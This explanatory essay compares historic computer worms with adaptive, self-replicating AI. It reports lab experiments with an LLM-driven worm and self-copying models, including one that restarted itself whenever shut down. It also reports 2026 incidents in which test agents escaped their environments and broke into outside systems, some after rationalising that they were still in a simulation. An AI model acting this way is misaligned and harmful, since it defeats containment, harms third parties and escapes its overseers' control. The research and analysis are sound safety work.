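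People who argue that an AI would be hard to stop cite the Morris worm, ILOVEYOU, Conficker, Stuxnet and WannaCry. They say unplugging machines did little in any of these outbreaks, because the software was already multiplying out of reach. Sceptics can answer that each outbreak either ended or became a tolerable nuisance. Both descriptions contain a good deal of truth, because a worm that is easy to stop on one computer can be very hard to stop everywhere.

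### Did unplugging computers help?

Switching off an infected computer stopped any of these worms on that computer. Restarting was enough to remove Slammer, because it existed only in the computer's memory, but an unpatched computer would soon be infected again.

Being offline also protected computers that a worm had not yet reached. NotPetya came close to wiping all the data of the shipping company Maersk in 2017. Halstead and Righetti mention that one backup server, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the worm struck. Ukraine's postal service tried to shut down its systems after discovering NotPetya, but it was too late to stop the worm from infecting 70 percent of its computers.

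Ending a whole outbreak this way was much harder. The infected machines belonged to thousands or millions of people, many of whom hadn't noticed anything wrong, and nobody had the authority to disconnect all the machines. The warning is right about this, and the same problem would arise with an AI system that had spread to many owners' machines. But people had other ways to stop worms, such as patches and filters. Two of the five programs on the list, Stuxnet and WannaCry, are odd examples of software that nobody can turn off, because both contained a kill switch.

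ILOVEYOU is better evidence for the point about persuasion. It arrived as an email attachment in 2000 and reached about 50 million computers within ten days because people kept opening it. An AI system that could write a different message to each person and answer their doubts might persuade even more people, so adaptation strengthens this part of the argument. However, email filters later made such worms much less of a threat, even though people were still as easy to fool.

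Nobody has eradicated the famous worms. Security companies keep copies for research, and these are nearly harmless because people have patched or thrown away most of the machines they could infect. A stored AI model also does nothing until somebody runs it, so stopping it may not require deleting every copy. But a model that can find new flaws could still be dangerous years after its release, whereas Slammer became useless as the one flaw it exploited disappeared.

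### Is an AI model too large to hide?

One objection is that AI models are far too big to spread like viruses. A virus rarely takes up more than a few megabytes, so people can download it without noticing. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from 2025, takes up about 400 gigabytes in one common version, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. Downloading it over a 100-megabit connection would take about nine hours, and it wouldn't fit on a typical laptop. If more capable models are larger still, even fewer computers could store them unnoticed.

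This is a good objection to the idea of a large AI model hiding on home computers. It is weaker for data centres, where a few hundred gigabytes of data is not unusual. There, the model's use of processors would probably be harder to hide than its files. The owner of the processors may notice heavy use or a higher bill. Some owners won't, since criminals already steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency and don't always get caught quickly.

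A smaller model might also be enough. A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 14 gigabytes, or about 4 when compressed. The compressed version could be downloaded over the same connection in five or six minutes, and a good home computer can run it. Perhaps only very large models can spread and survive without help, but the adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 used small models, and small models keep getting better. The size objection therefore depends on how large a model must be to spread and survive without help.

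An AI system might not need to hide if it could pay for its own computers. In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who doesn't "buy into AI doomerism", works out what a self-copying system would need. He thinks it could earn money from freelance work, rewards for reporting software flaws, or crime, and that one large reward might pay for several months of computing. If its resources ran low, it could accept less accurate results to keep running. A system that rented computers wouldn't have to break into any, but people would have a way to stop it that they didn't have with worms, because the rental company could close its account if it found out what the customer was.

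### Why large worms became rare

The sceptics' best evidence is that there have been so few large worms since about 2005. Halstead and Righetti examined the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. The list includes only worms that affected a significant number of companies and had publicly claimed damage of more than $800 million. Thirteen of the 17 appeared between 1999 and 2004, and individual hackers probably wrote eight of those. Two more came in 2007 and 2008, then none until WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to North Korea and Russia.

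The damage estimates behind the list are very unreliable. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and the figure on the list is $65 billion. If people exaggerated damage more in the early 2000s than later, some of the early worms shouldn't be on the list, but Halstead and Righetti found no reason to think they did. Several of the early worms certainly infected enormous numbers of machines, and ILOVEYOU reached more than 200 times as many as WannaCry, so the decline is probably real.

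Better security explains much of the decline in worms. Most of the early worms spread by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that was catching over 90 percent of unwanted mail by the following year. It also began releasing patches on a regular schedule. In 2004 it changed the default update settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 percent. Malware also became more work to write. ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks, and Halstead and Righetti cite a study in which the average effort rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

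Rohlf adds other reasons for the decline of worms. Spies and criminals came to value software flaws too highly to waste a good one on a worm that would attract attention. The internet also came to run on a greater variety of systems, so a single exploit reached fewer of them. Defenders got better at detecting outbreaks and organised to neutralise worms as they spread. He concedes that such worms are still possible.

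Most of these changes meant that fewer worms got loose. The record since 2005 contains much less evidence about whether people can stop a worm that is already loose, partly because an attacker who chooses a quiet break-in over a worm leaves no outbreak to contain. When attackers did release worms with powerful exploits in 2017, defenders did badly. NotPetya spread through whole companies, and defenders stopped WannaCry largely by accident.

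Some outbreaks also did less harm than they could have because the attackers held back. Conficker's creators controlled about ten million machines but never used them for a major attack. According to Halstead and Righetti, the worm had attracted so much attention that its creators feared prosecution. EternalRocks, another 2017 worm, used seven of the hacking tools leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), and its author shut it down within weeks after it made the news. Rohlf doubts that the law would deter an AI system as easily, because there is "no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers".

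The reasons for the decline would therefore not all carry over to an AI system that could adapt:

| Why large worms became rare | Would it hold back an adaptive AI system? |
|---|---|
| Email filters | Partly, but it could try other routes |
| Faster patching | Until it found another flaw |
| Software that is harder to exploit | Yes, but less so the better it is at finding flaws |
| Greater variety of systems | Less than it holds back a worm, since the AI could write an attack for each |
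| Detection of suspicious activity | Often, since it would still have to contact other machines and copy itself |
| Attackers' preference for secrecy | Only if secrecy suited its goal, and it might spread quietly |
| Fear of prosecution | Probably not, unless a person controlled it |

Detection is the most encouraging part of this history. Halstead and Righetti explain that modern security software looks for unusual activity as well as known malicious code. A program that scans a network or sends many messages can set off an alarm even if nobody has seen its methods before. An adaptive program could try to avoid this by spreading slowly, but that would give people more time to find it in other ways.

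A sceptic could also put less weight on past outbreaks and more on the defences themselves, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests is a brittle protection, because the model often can't tell what its work is for. An email it writes for a marketing campaign may look just like one for a fraud. They say the main defences should therefore be outside the model, such as email filters, secure browsers and programs that find flaws before attackers do. They note that such defences took decades to become effective against human attackers, and they think people can strengthen them against AI.

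Narayanan and Kapoor classify an AI agent that escapes and copies itself as misaligned, meaning it acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They expect the same outside defences to help. They also think a badly behaved system would rarely get far, because organisations would test it on unimportant work before trusting it with anything serious. That is reasonable to expect of a company choosing software, but not of somebody who releases a harmful program on purpose, which is how nearly all the famous worms began.

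Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available, including through open-weight models, partly because defenders need it and partly because they fear a concentration of power. But they acknowledge that if uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, this policy could help to release it. The history of worms can't settle whether it is possible, because that depends on what future AI systems will be able to do.

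### How much worse the 2017 worms could have been

Both 2017 worms could easily have done more harm, so the record that sceptics cite looks partly like luck. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, and the number was doubling roughly every 1.2 hours when Marcus Hutchins registered the address that served as its kill switch. Registering the address slowed the worm sharply but didn't stop it. Halstead and Righetti explain that some networks may have blocked the strange-looking address as a precaution. Copies of the worm on those networks would have received no answer and kept encrypting files.

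The security company Kryptos Logic estimated that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections, counting repeat infections of the same machines. Halstead and Righetti calculated that if the worm had kept doubling at the same rate and no one had installed the patch, it would have reached 444 million computers after another 13 hours. That is slightly more than the 400 million or so it could infect. At a constant cost per machine, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion.

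They don't believe this figure, for good reasons. The worm would have slowed down as it ran out of new targets, and people would have had more time to disconnect their machines. Damage also doesn't grow in proportion to infections. A company that has to close when a tenth of its computers fail doesn't lose ten times as much when the rest fail too.

NotPetya spread only within networks, so its makers could have made it much more destructive by letting it jump between them, as WannaCry did. Halstead and Righetti scaled up its effects on Ukraine to the whole world in two ways. A Ukrainian minister had said it cost the country 0.5 percent of its annual output, and the same share of world output would be $408 billion. Another official had said it destroyed 5 percent of the country's computers. The same share worldwide would be 100 million machines, which they priced at $500 each. They gave the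 total as $25 billion, but the product is $50 billion.

The insurance market Lloyd's had separately estimated that a hypothetical worldwide ransomware worm would infect tens of millions of computers and cause losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst versions of the 2017 worms could have cost around $100 billion. They treat this as close to the upper end of the damage a similar worm could do now, because security has improved. For example, Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user whose computer had been infected by WannaCry.

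These estimates don't fully support either side. The two worms together caused roughly $11 billion in damage, perhaps a tenth of what one bad version might have caused, and skilful defence doesn't explain most of the difference. Yet even $100 billion in damage would have been only about 0.1 percent of the world's annual output. That is far from the catastrophe people fear from superintelligent AI, at least if the worm's behaviour was fixed.

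### What AI could do for human attackers

Halstead and Righetti were mainly interested in people who use AI to write worms. They left out worms that change their own code after release, although they recommend studying them. Their results are therefore about how many dangerous worms people might release, and provide little evidence about how hard it would be to stop one that adapts.

They think the main obstacle for attackers is finding what they call an "elite exploit". Such an exploit gives an attacker a high level of remote control over a machine without its user clicking on anything, and it works against software on more than 10 million systems. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, the exploit that both 2017 worms used.

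The leak that made both worms possible was something like a natural experiment, and it suggests that powerful exploits were scarce even for governments. Russia and North Korea may have been unable to make such an exploit themselves, or they may have had some and saved them for spying. The leak also shows that having an exploit isn't quite enough, because thousands of individual hackers had access to EternalBlue and none of them released a comparable worm before most people had installed the patch.

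To estimate how AI might change this, Halstead and Righetti ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, some of them cybersecurity experts and some "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in the summer of 2025, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered a second round that winter. Respondents had to imagine that anyone could download an AI model with no safeguards, and that it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to make an elite exploit with three months of full-time work.

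| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | With AI help for hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

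The estimated increases in damage are more informative than the totals, because Halstead and Righetti themselves find the starting figures for total damage implausible. Worms that destroy data had cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. Using their own model, which multiplies the chance of a major attack by its likely cost, they estimate that AI help would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack might change how everyone else behaved.

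With so few respondents, one or two different answers could have moved the experts' medians a good deal. Respondents also disagreed strongly with Halstead and Righetti, and with each other, about some of the inputs. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that any experienced team of ten hackers would want to release such a worm in a given year at 4 percent, while the median expert put it at 60 percent and the median superforecaster at 90 percent. For individual hackers, who are far more numerous, Halstead and Righetti's figures and both medians were closer together, at 85 to 99 percent. Even there, respondents' answers varied widely.

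AI has since improved faster than the respondents expected. They thought the level of AI help described in the survey would arrive around 2030, but in April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Anthropic gave Mythos a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced 181 working exploits. An earlier model had produced two from the same set in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti think that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, might already provide that level of help.

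Mythos also makes the history of patching less reassuring. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so people installing patches have always been in a race with people exploiting the flaws. WannaCry appeared about two months after the patch for the flaw it used, and the gap was even longer for Slammer. Mythos produced its first working exploit for a Windows flaw 31 minutes after the patch came out, which is hardly enough time for even a careful company to update all its computers.

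The median survey respondents in both groups thought companies could reduce the danger by keeping such models on their own servers, with safeguards, or by giving defenders access four months before everyone else. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. With worms, too, prevention has worked better than trying to stop them after they have spread.

### What changes if the worm finds new methods?

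A standard epidemic model, with patching in place of immunity, shows why it matters so much whether a worm's behaviour is fixed. The numbers here are invented. While nearly every machine is still vulnerable, each infected machine infects two others a day. People clean and patch each infected machine after one day on average.

Let *v* be the share of machines that are vulnerable, *i* the share that are infected and *p* the share that are patched. Let *w* be the rate at which patched machines become vulnerable again because the worm has found a new method. Then:

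dv/dt = w × p − 2 × v × i

di/dt = 2 × v × i − i

dp/dt = i − w × p

For a worm with fixed behaviour, *w* is zero and patched machines stay safe. The outbreak grows while more than half of the machines are vulnerable, and peaks with about 15 percent infected at once. It then dies out because too many of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected or patched.

To find the share *z* that it infects in total, consider how a machine could escape. Over the whole outbreak, each machine faces an average of 2 × *z* attempts. If the attempts are random, the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−2z), so:

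z = 1 − e^(−2z)

The solution is about 0.80, so about four-fifths of the machines catch the worm before the outbreak ends. Both a sceptic who described this outbreak as contained and someone who warns about worms and described it as a disaster would be right.

If the worm adapts so that 10 percent of patched machines become vulnerable again each day (*w* = 0.1), the outbreak no longer dies out. It settles at a level where new infections balance repairs, which happens when half of the machines are vulnerable. The other half are infected or patched, and by the last equation *i* = 0.1 × *p*, so about 45.5 percent of machines are patched and about 4.5 percent are infected.

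The steady 4.5 percent is the share of machines infected at any one moment, so it can't be compared directly with the 80 percent. People would repair 4.5 percent of all machines every day, and the worm would infect just as many. Every 18 days, it would cause as many infections as the fixed worm caused in its entire outbreak. If each infection destroyed data, the adaptive worm would soon do far more harm.

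The result depends heavily on how fast each side adapts:

| Repairs per infected machine per day | Patched machines that become vulnerable again each day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 80% infected in total, then the worm dies out |
| 1 | 1% | About 0.5% infected at any time |
| 1 | 10% | About 4.5% infected at any time |
| 1 | 50% | About 17% infected at any time |
| 1.5 | 10% | About 1.6% infected at any time |
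| 2 | 10% | The worm dies out |

Even slow adaptation keeps the worm going in this model, though at a low level. In reality, a worm with only a few copies left might disappear by chance. Defenders can also end the outbreak while the worm is still adapting, if they repair machines as fast as it infects them. To do this, they could automate repairs or slow the worm by detecting and blocking its traffic.

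If people patched half of the machines in advance, the fixed worm could never take off, because each infected machine would infect at most one other before its repair. The adaptive worm would also fail at first, but its discoveries would gradually weaken that protection, and people would have to keep adding to it.

Actual patching is much slower than in the model. In 2021, after attackers had begun exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, people took ten days to patch 80 percent of the affected servers, which Halstead and Righetti consider unusually fast. That is a rate of about 0.16 a day. If people repaired infected machines no faster than this, the adaptive worm would settle at about 35 percent. They would probably repair a machine faster if it had visibly stopped working, but a worm could last longer by not causing any obvious trouble.

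The assumption that the worm keeps finding new methods at the same rate may be too pessimistic. Software contains a limited number of serious flaws, and defenders can use AI to look for them too. Halstead and Righetti expect better AI tools to help attackers more than defenders for the first two weeks to three months, because people still have to install the patches. After perhaps six to twelve months, defenders should start to benefit from new software that its makers checked with the same tools before selling it. This would lower *w* in the model. If *w* fell to zero and stayed there, the adaptive worm would run out of machines to infect, just as the fixed one did.

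## What have experiments with adaptive worms found?

Researchers have built a worm that finds new methods of attack as it spreads. Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, published their results in June 2026. Their worm used an open-weight AI model from 2025, small enough to run on one graphics processor, to work out an attack on each machine it reached. The experiment provides evidence about adaptive worms that Slammer and Stuxnet couldn't, though only from a laboratory.

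### How the adaptive worm worked

The team built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software), including servers, workstations and small connected devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one flaw. Some were documented flaws in particular programs, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited. Others were ordinary mistakes, such as an unchanged default password. The worm started on a single machine with no information about the others. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without helping the worm.

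Small AI models are too unreliable to do this alone. They tend to repeat failed attacks, lose track of passwords they have found and write faulty code. The researchers therefore wrote a harness, a surrounding program that divided the work into stages, kept notes and gave the model advice for its current target. It also made the model check each plan against earlier failures and try a different idea after several failures in a row. Guan and colleagues think small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information, and that their reasoning was already good enough.

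In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. (The paper gives 23.1 machines as 73.8 percent of the network, but the network had 33 machines, so the correct figure is 70 percent. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws gives 73.8 percent.) In two runs, the copies reached a seventh generation.

The worm identified the right flaw 82 percent of the time, but only 44 percent of its attempts to exploit one succeeded. When an attempt failed, the worm had usually chosen a suitable attack but written bad code for it. It made up for this by trying again. If attempts are independent, a 44 percent chance of success becomes 69 percent after two tries and 82 percent after three. Copies on different machines kept returning to the difficult targets, and each tried a somewhat different approach.

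The team also prepared three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. It used published information, which the harness let it look up, rather than discovering the flaws itself. For two of the machines, a single document of public instructions was enough. This matters for patching because Guan and colleagues say a worm like theirs could start using a new flaw within hours of its publication.

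### Encoded and generated logic

Guan and colleagues say that older worms ran on "encoded logic" and theirs runs on "generated logic". An older worm carries attacks written in advance, and each works only if the target is set up as the programmer expected. The new worm examines the target, identifies a possible weakness, writes an attack and revises it if it fails. The difference between encoded and generated logic is close to the one between fixed and adaptive behaviour. The new worm counts as adaptive because even the people who built it could not have listed every attack it would use.

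WannaCry could not have spread if everyone had patched the flaw it exploited, but patching that flaw throughout the test network would have kept the new worm out of only a few machines. A patch can still protect an individual machine if it removes the last flaw that the worm could use there. To stop the worm from spreading, though, defenders would have to repair many different flaws, including reused passwords and bad settings, which no patch can fix. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, told The Standard in *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that defenders would have to anticipate every vulnerability a device might have.

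Nobody repaired anything during the runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the worm could find new methods faster than people could make repairs.

The researchers also wrote some of the worm's logic themselves, including the stages, the library of advice and the tools it used to copy itself. They added the copying tools because the model made too many mistakes without them. With the tools, the worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it had taken over, and the model mostly dealt with problems when the standard procedure failed. A few times, the worm rewrote parts of its own code without being told to, either after failed attempts or to get around security controls.

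Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* quotes David Lie, a Toronto professor who wasn't one of the authors, as saying that earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions, but this one "can learn". That is true in a limited sense. The model didn't change, but the worm recorded what it learned in notes and in a shared store of passwords. Unlike Slammer's copies, which retained and shared no information, one copy of this worm could find a password that helped another copy break into a different machine.

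Some people have replied that AI worms are decades old, citing ANIMAL, a 1970s program for Univac mainframes. It learned to identify animals by asking users questions, and it spread from computer to computer with the help of another program, PERVADE. But ANIMAL learned only about animals, which didn't help it reach other computers, and its method of spreading was as fixed as Slammer's.

### How realistic was the test?

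The network was easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine had a flaw that the worm could use, every machine could reach every other, and no security software was set up to stop the attacks. A real company has many well-protected machines, where a worm would waste time and might set off alarms. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well the worm could reason about individual flaws. They didn't test whether it could find a few weak machines among many strong ones, or survive people actively trying to remove it.

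Other choices made the worm weaker than a criminal's version might be. The model was small and, even at the time, not among the best available. The researchers also chose not to give the worm any way to hide, so it left traces that ordinary monitoring could pick up. They warn that an attacker could use the same reasoning abilities to avoid detection.

The main runs did not test whether the worm could spread using only stolen computing power, so Clark's (2026) description of it in *Import AI 467* as "a persistent, self-sufficient virus" needs a qualification. In all 15 runs, the model ran on processors that the researchers supplied, because they had only 30 and wanted to test several networks at once. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine in about 69 percent of 32 attempts. The researchers say that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had also had to do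 this in the main runs.

People also designed the worm, gave it its goal and released it, as Papernot stressed in his interview. The experiment is good evidence about what a malicious person could do with a freely available model, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI system would start spreading without being asked.

On their project page, Guan and colleagues argue that cheap automated attacks make every connected machine a potential target, if only as a base for attacking others. Slammer and Conficker already infected whatever they could reach, but adaptive worms can also tailor the attack to each machine. Tailoring used to take a skilled person's time, and few people would have spent it on an unimportant machine such as a café's old laptop.

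Most of the proposed defences are familiar. Companies can divide their networks into sections so that a worm in one can't easily reach the others, require users and programs to prove their identity for every access, and install less software. They can also monitor for the traces the worm left. AI can help them find their own weaknesses first, but only if they test and install the repairs quickly. Lie similarly points out that AI can fix flaws as well as attack them.

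Dividing the network is probably the most reassuring of these proposals, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the worm's next method. If two machines can't communicate, an attack can't spread from one to the other, however clever it is. The researchers relied on the same principle to keep the worm in the laboratory, and it didn't get out. Since the worm could rewrite its own code, they put every restriction outside the virtual machines, where it had no access, and used several independent layers.

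### Can AI models copy themselves?

Earlier experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai tested copying without the break-ins. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) defined self-replication as a running AI system creating another one that has the same functions, stays running and is separate from the original. In a larger follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models ten attempts each, and 11 models succeeded at least once. The most successful model copied itself in seven of its ten attempts. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, did so in three.

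Pan and colleagues gave the models the credentials for a second machine and told them directly to copy themselves there, so the models didn't have to break into anything. They still had to work out the procedure, find missing software and recover from their own mistakes, which made the task harder than copying a file.

Some popular accounts mix up two tests and say that the 11 models copied themselves when told to avoid being killed. Pan and colleagues gave that instruction to one model, once, and it set up a service that restarted it whenever somebody shut it down. In another test, they told the same model to keep the system running through an upgrade that would have replaced it, and it copied itself to a new machine. They describe this as happening without explicit instructions, which is strictly correct, but telling a model to keep the system running comes close to asking for a copy.

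Popular accounts of this research also often begin with the Morris worm. They may add that later worms adapted by changing their code to avoid detection. Those changes only disguised the program. Devising a new attack is a much bigger step, and these accounts understate it when they present an AI worm as the next step in a steady progression.

Jessica Ji, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, objects that researchers often set up such scenarios in ways that encourage the behaviour, or prompt the model to produce it. This is a fair description of the Fudan tests. Her objection is strong against the conclusion that AI models are inclined to copy themselves, but much weaker against the conclusion that they can, because a test of ability has to ask the model to perform the task. Air and colleagues also make this distinction, and cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which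 saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests even as success on such tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The famous worms had no inclinations either, and spread because people released them.

Air and colleagues also required the models to break into the target computer. On a simple target, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, up from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Claude had no access to its own files, so it installed an open-weight model instead. The best open-weight model copied itself in 33 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Leaving out refusals makes a large difference for some models, one of which succeeded in 19 percent of the runs it didn't refuse but in only about 7 percent of all its runs.

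In one test, the researchers gave a single instruction to a model on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and copied itself there, and the copies went on to machines in Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The targets were easy because each had a single flaw and no defences. The researchers describe only one such chain, which is evidence that a chain can happen but not of how often it would.

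Anthropic has since studied whether a worm could run on cheap household devices. Its researchers ran a model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so a 300-word plan would take about 17 minutes. In a separate test, a very large model spread through all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials, but it installed a much smaller model on them and kept running elsewhere itself. The models small enough for such devices couldn't complete the task on their own, so no model in these tests spread by copying itself, as a worm does.

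Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, expects self-copying models to appear but thinks they are less new than they seem. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he points to Mirai, malware that took over many kinds of routers and cameras and disrupted much of the internet in 2016. Mirai needed some human work for each new kind of device. Bailey expects AI to do that work, which would change the economics of attack and defence without producing new kinds of attack.

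That may understate the difference. Mirai, like Conficker, adapted through changes its authors made, whereas each copy of an adaptive worm could find new methods on its own.

### A much slower worm than Slammer

The worm built by Guan and colleagues took about five days to reach half of its small network.

| Program | Machines reached | Time | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | About 67,500 | 10 minutes | The internet |
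| Chain of copies in the test by Air and colleagues | 3 | 2 hours 41 minutes | Prepared machines, one after another |
| Worm built by Guan and colleagues | About 16 | About 5 days | Prepared network of 33 machines |

Doubling times give a fairer comparison than totals, because Slammer had the whole internet to infect and the newer programs did not. The adaptive worm went from one machine to about 17, which is roughly four doublings, so each doubling took about 29 hours on average, against 8.5 seconds for Slammer. At 29 hours per doubling, and with no shortage of targets, the adaptive worm would have needed about 20 days to reach 75,000 machines.

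Even that calculation is unreliable, because the number of infected machines grew at a roughly steady rate at first and then more slowly. At about three new machines a day, the worm would take more than 60 years to infect 75,000. Neither figure is a forecast, because a network of 33 machines is too small to show how the worm would grow if it had many more targets and could capture many more processors.

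Guan and colleagues explain that the worm was slow because it adapted to each target, which took hundreds of calls to the model to examine the machine, plan an attack and write the code. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that a worm could combine Slammer's speed with an agent's ability to adapt to each machine. The adaptive worm would have to spread about 12,000 times faster to match Slammer's doubling time.

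Better hardware and models will make adaptive worms faster, as the authors say, but worms don't need to be as fast as Slammer to be dangerous. Five days is already less than the ten days that organisations typically took to detect an intrusion, and less than the ten days that people needed to patch most of the affected Exchange servers in 2021. A worm that didn't hide its activity might well be noticed sooner. But even at this slower pace, a worm could do harm before people respond, at least in organisations that respond as slowly as these did.

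### Agents that got out of their tests

During 2026, AI agents also reached real systems in tests that their developers had meant to keep isolated. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. After a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic put the number of incidents at four.

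None of Anthropic's first three cases involved a worm. The company says Claude didn't copy itself out of its environment or deliberately try to escape. Claude was told to find hidden information in a simulation that supposedly had no internet access, but somebody had mistakenly left the connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a case of a model having bad aims. That explanation fits OpenAI's July incident less well, because those models had to break through a barrier.

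The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and carried on. The second recognised that what it was about to do would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped, which Knight Capital's order router could never have done. An adaptive program can therefore be safer than a fixed one if it recognises a mistake and acts on it, though two of these three models failed to do so. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.

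Anthropic tried to contact the affected organisations. The two it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, although some had happened months earlier.

Another case followed at OpenAI on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes an agent in training that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results during an ordinary search task, the agent tried other ways to find the answer and eventually reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. A program with fixed behaviour would have failed to find the answer without looking for another route.

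OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It restarted training on 1 October, this time without access to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company had also used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found flaws in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside. The containment in the worm experiment held, but the model in that experiment was much weaker.

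Papernot now recommends that developers keep new models disconnected from the internet until they understand how the models behave. He also wants mandatory reporting of security incidents, because outsiders learn only what the companies choose to release.
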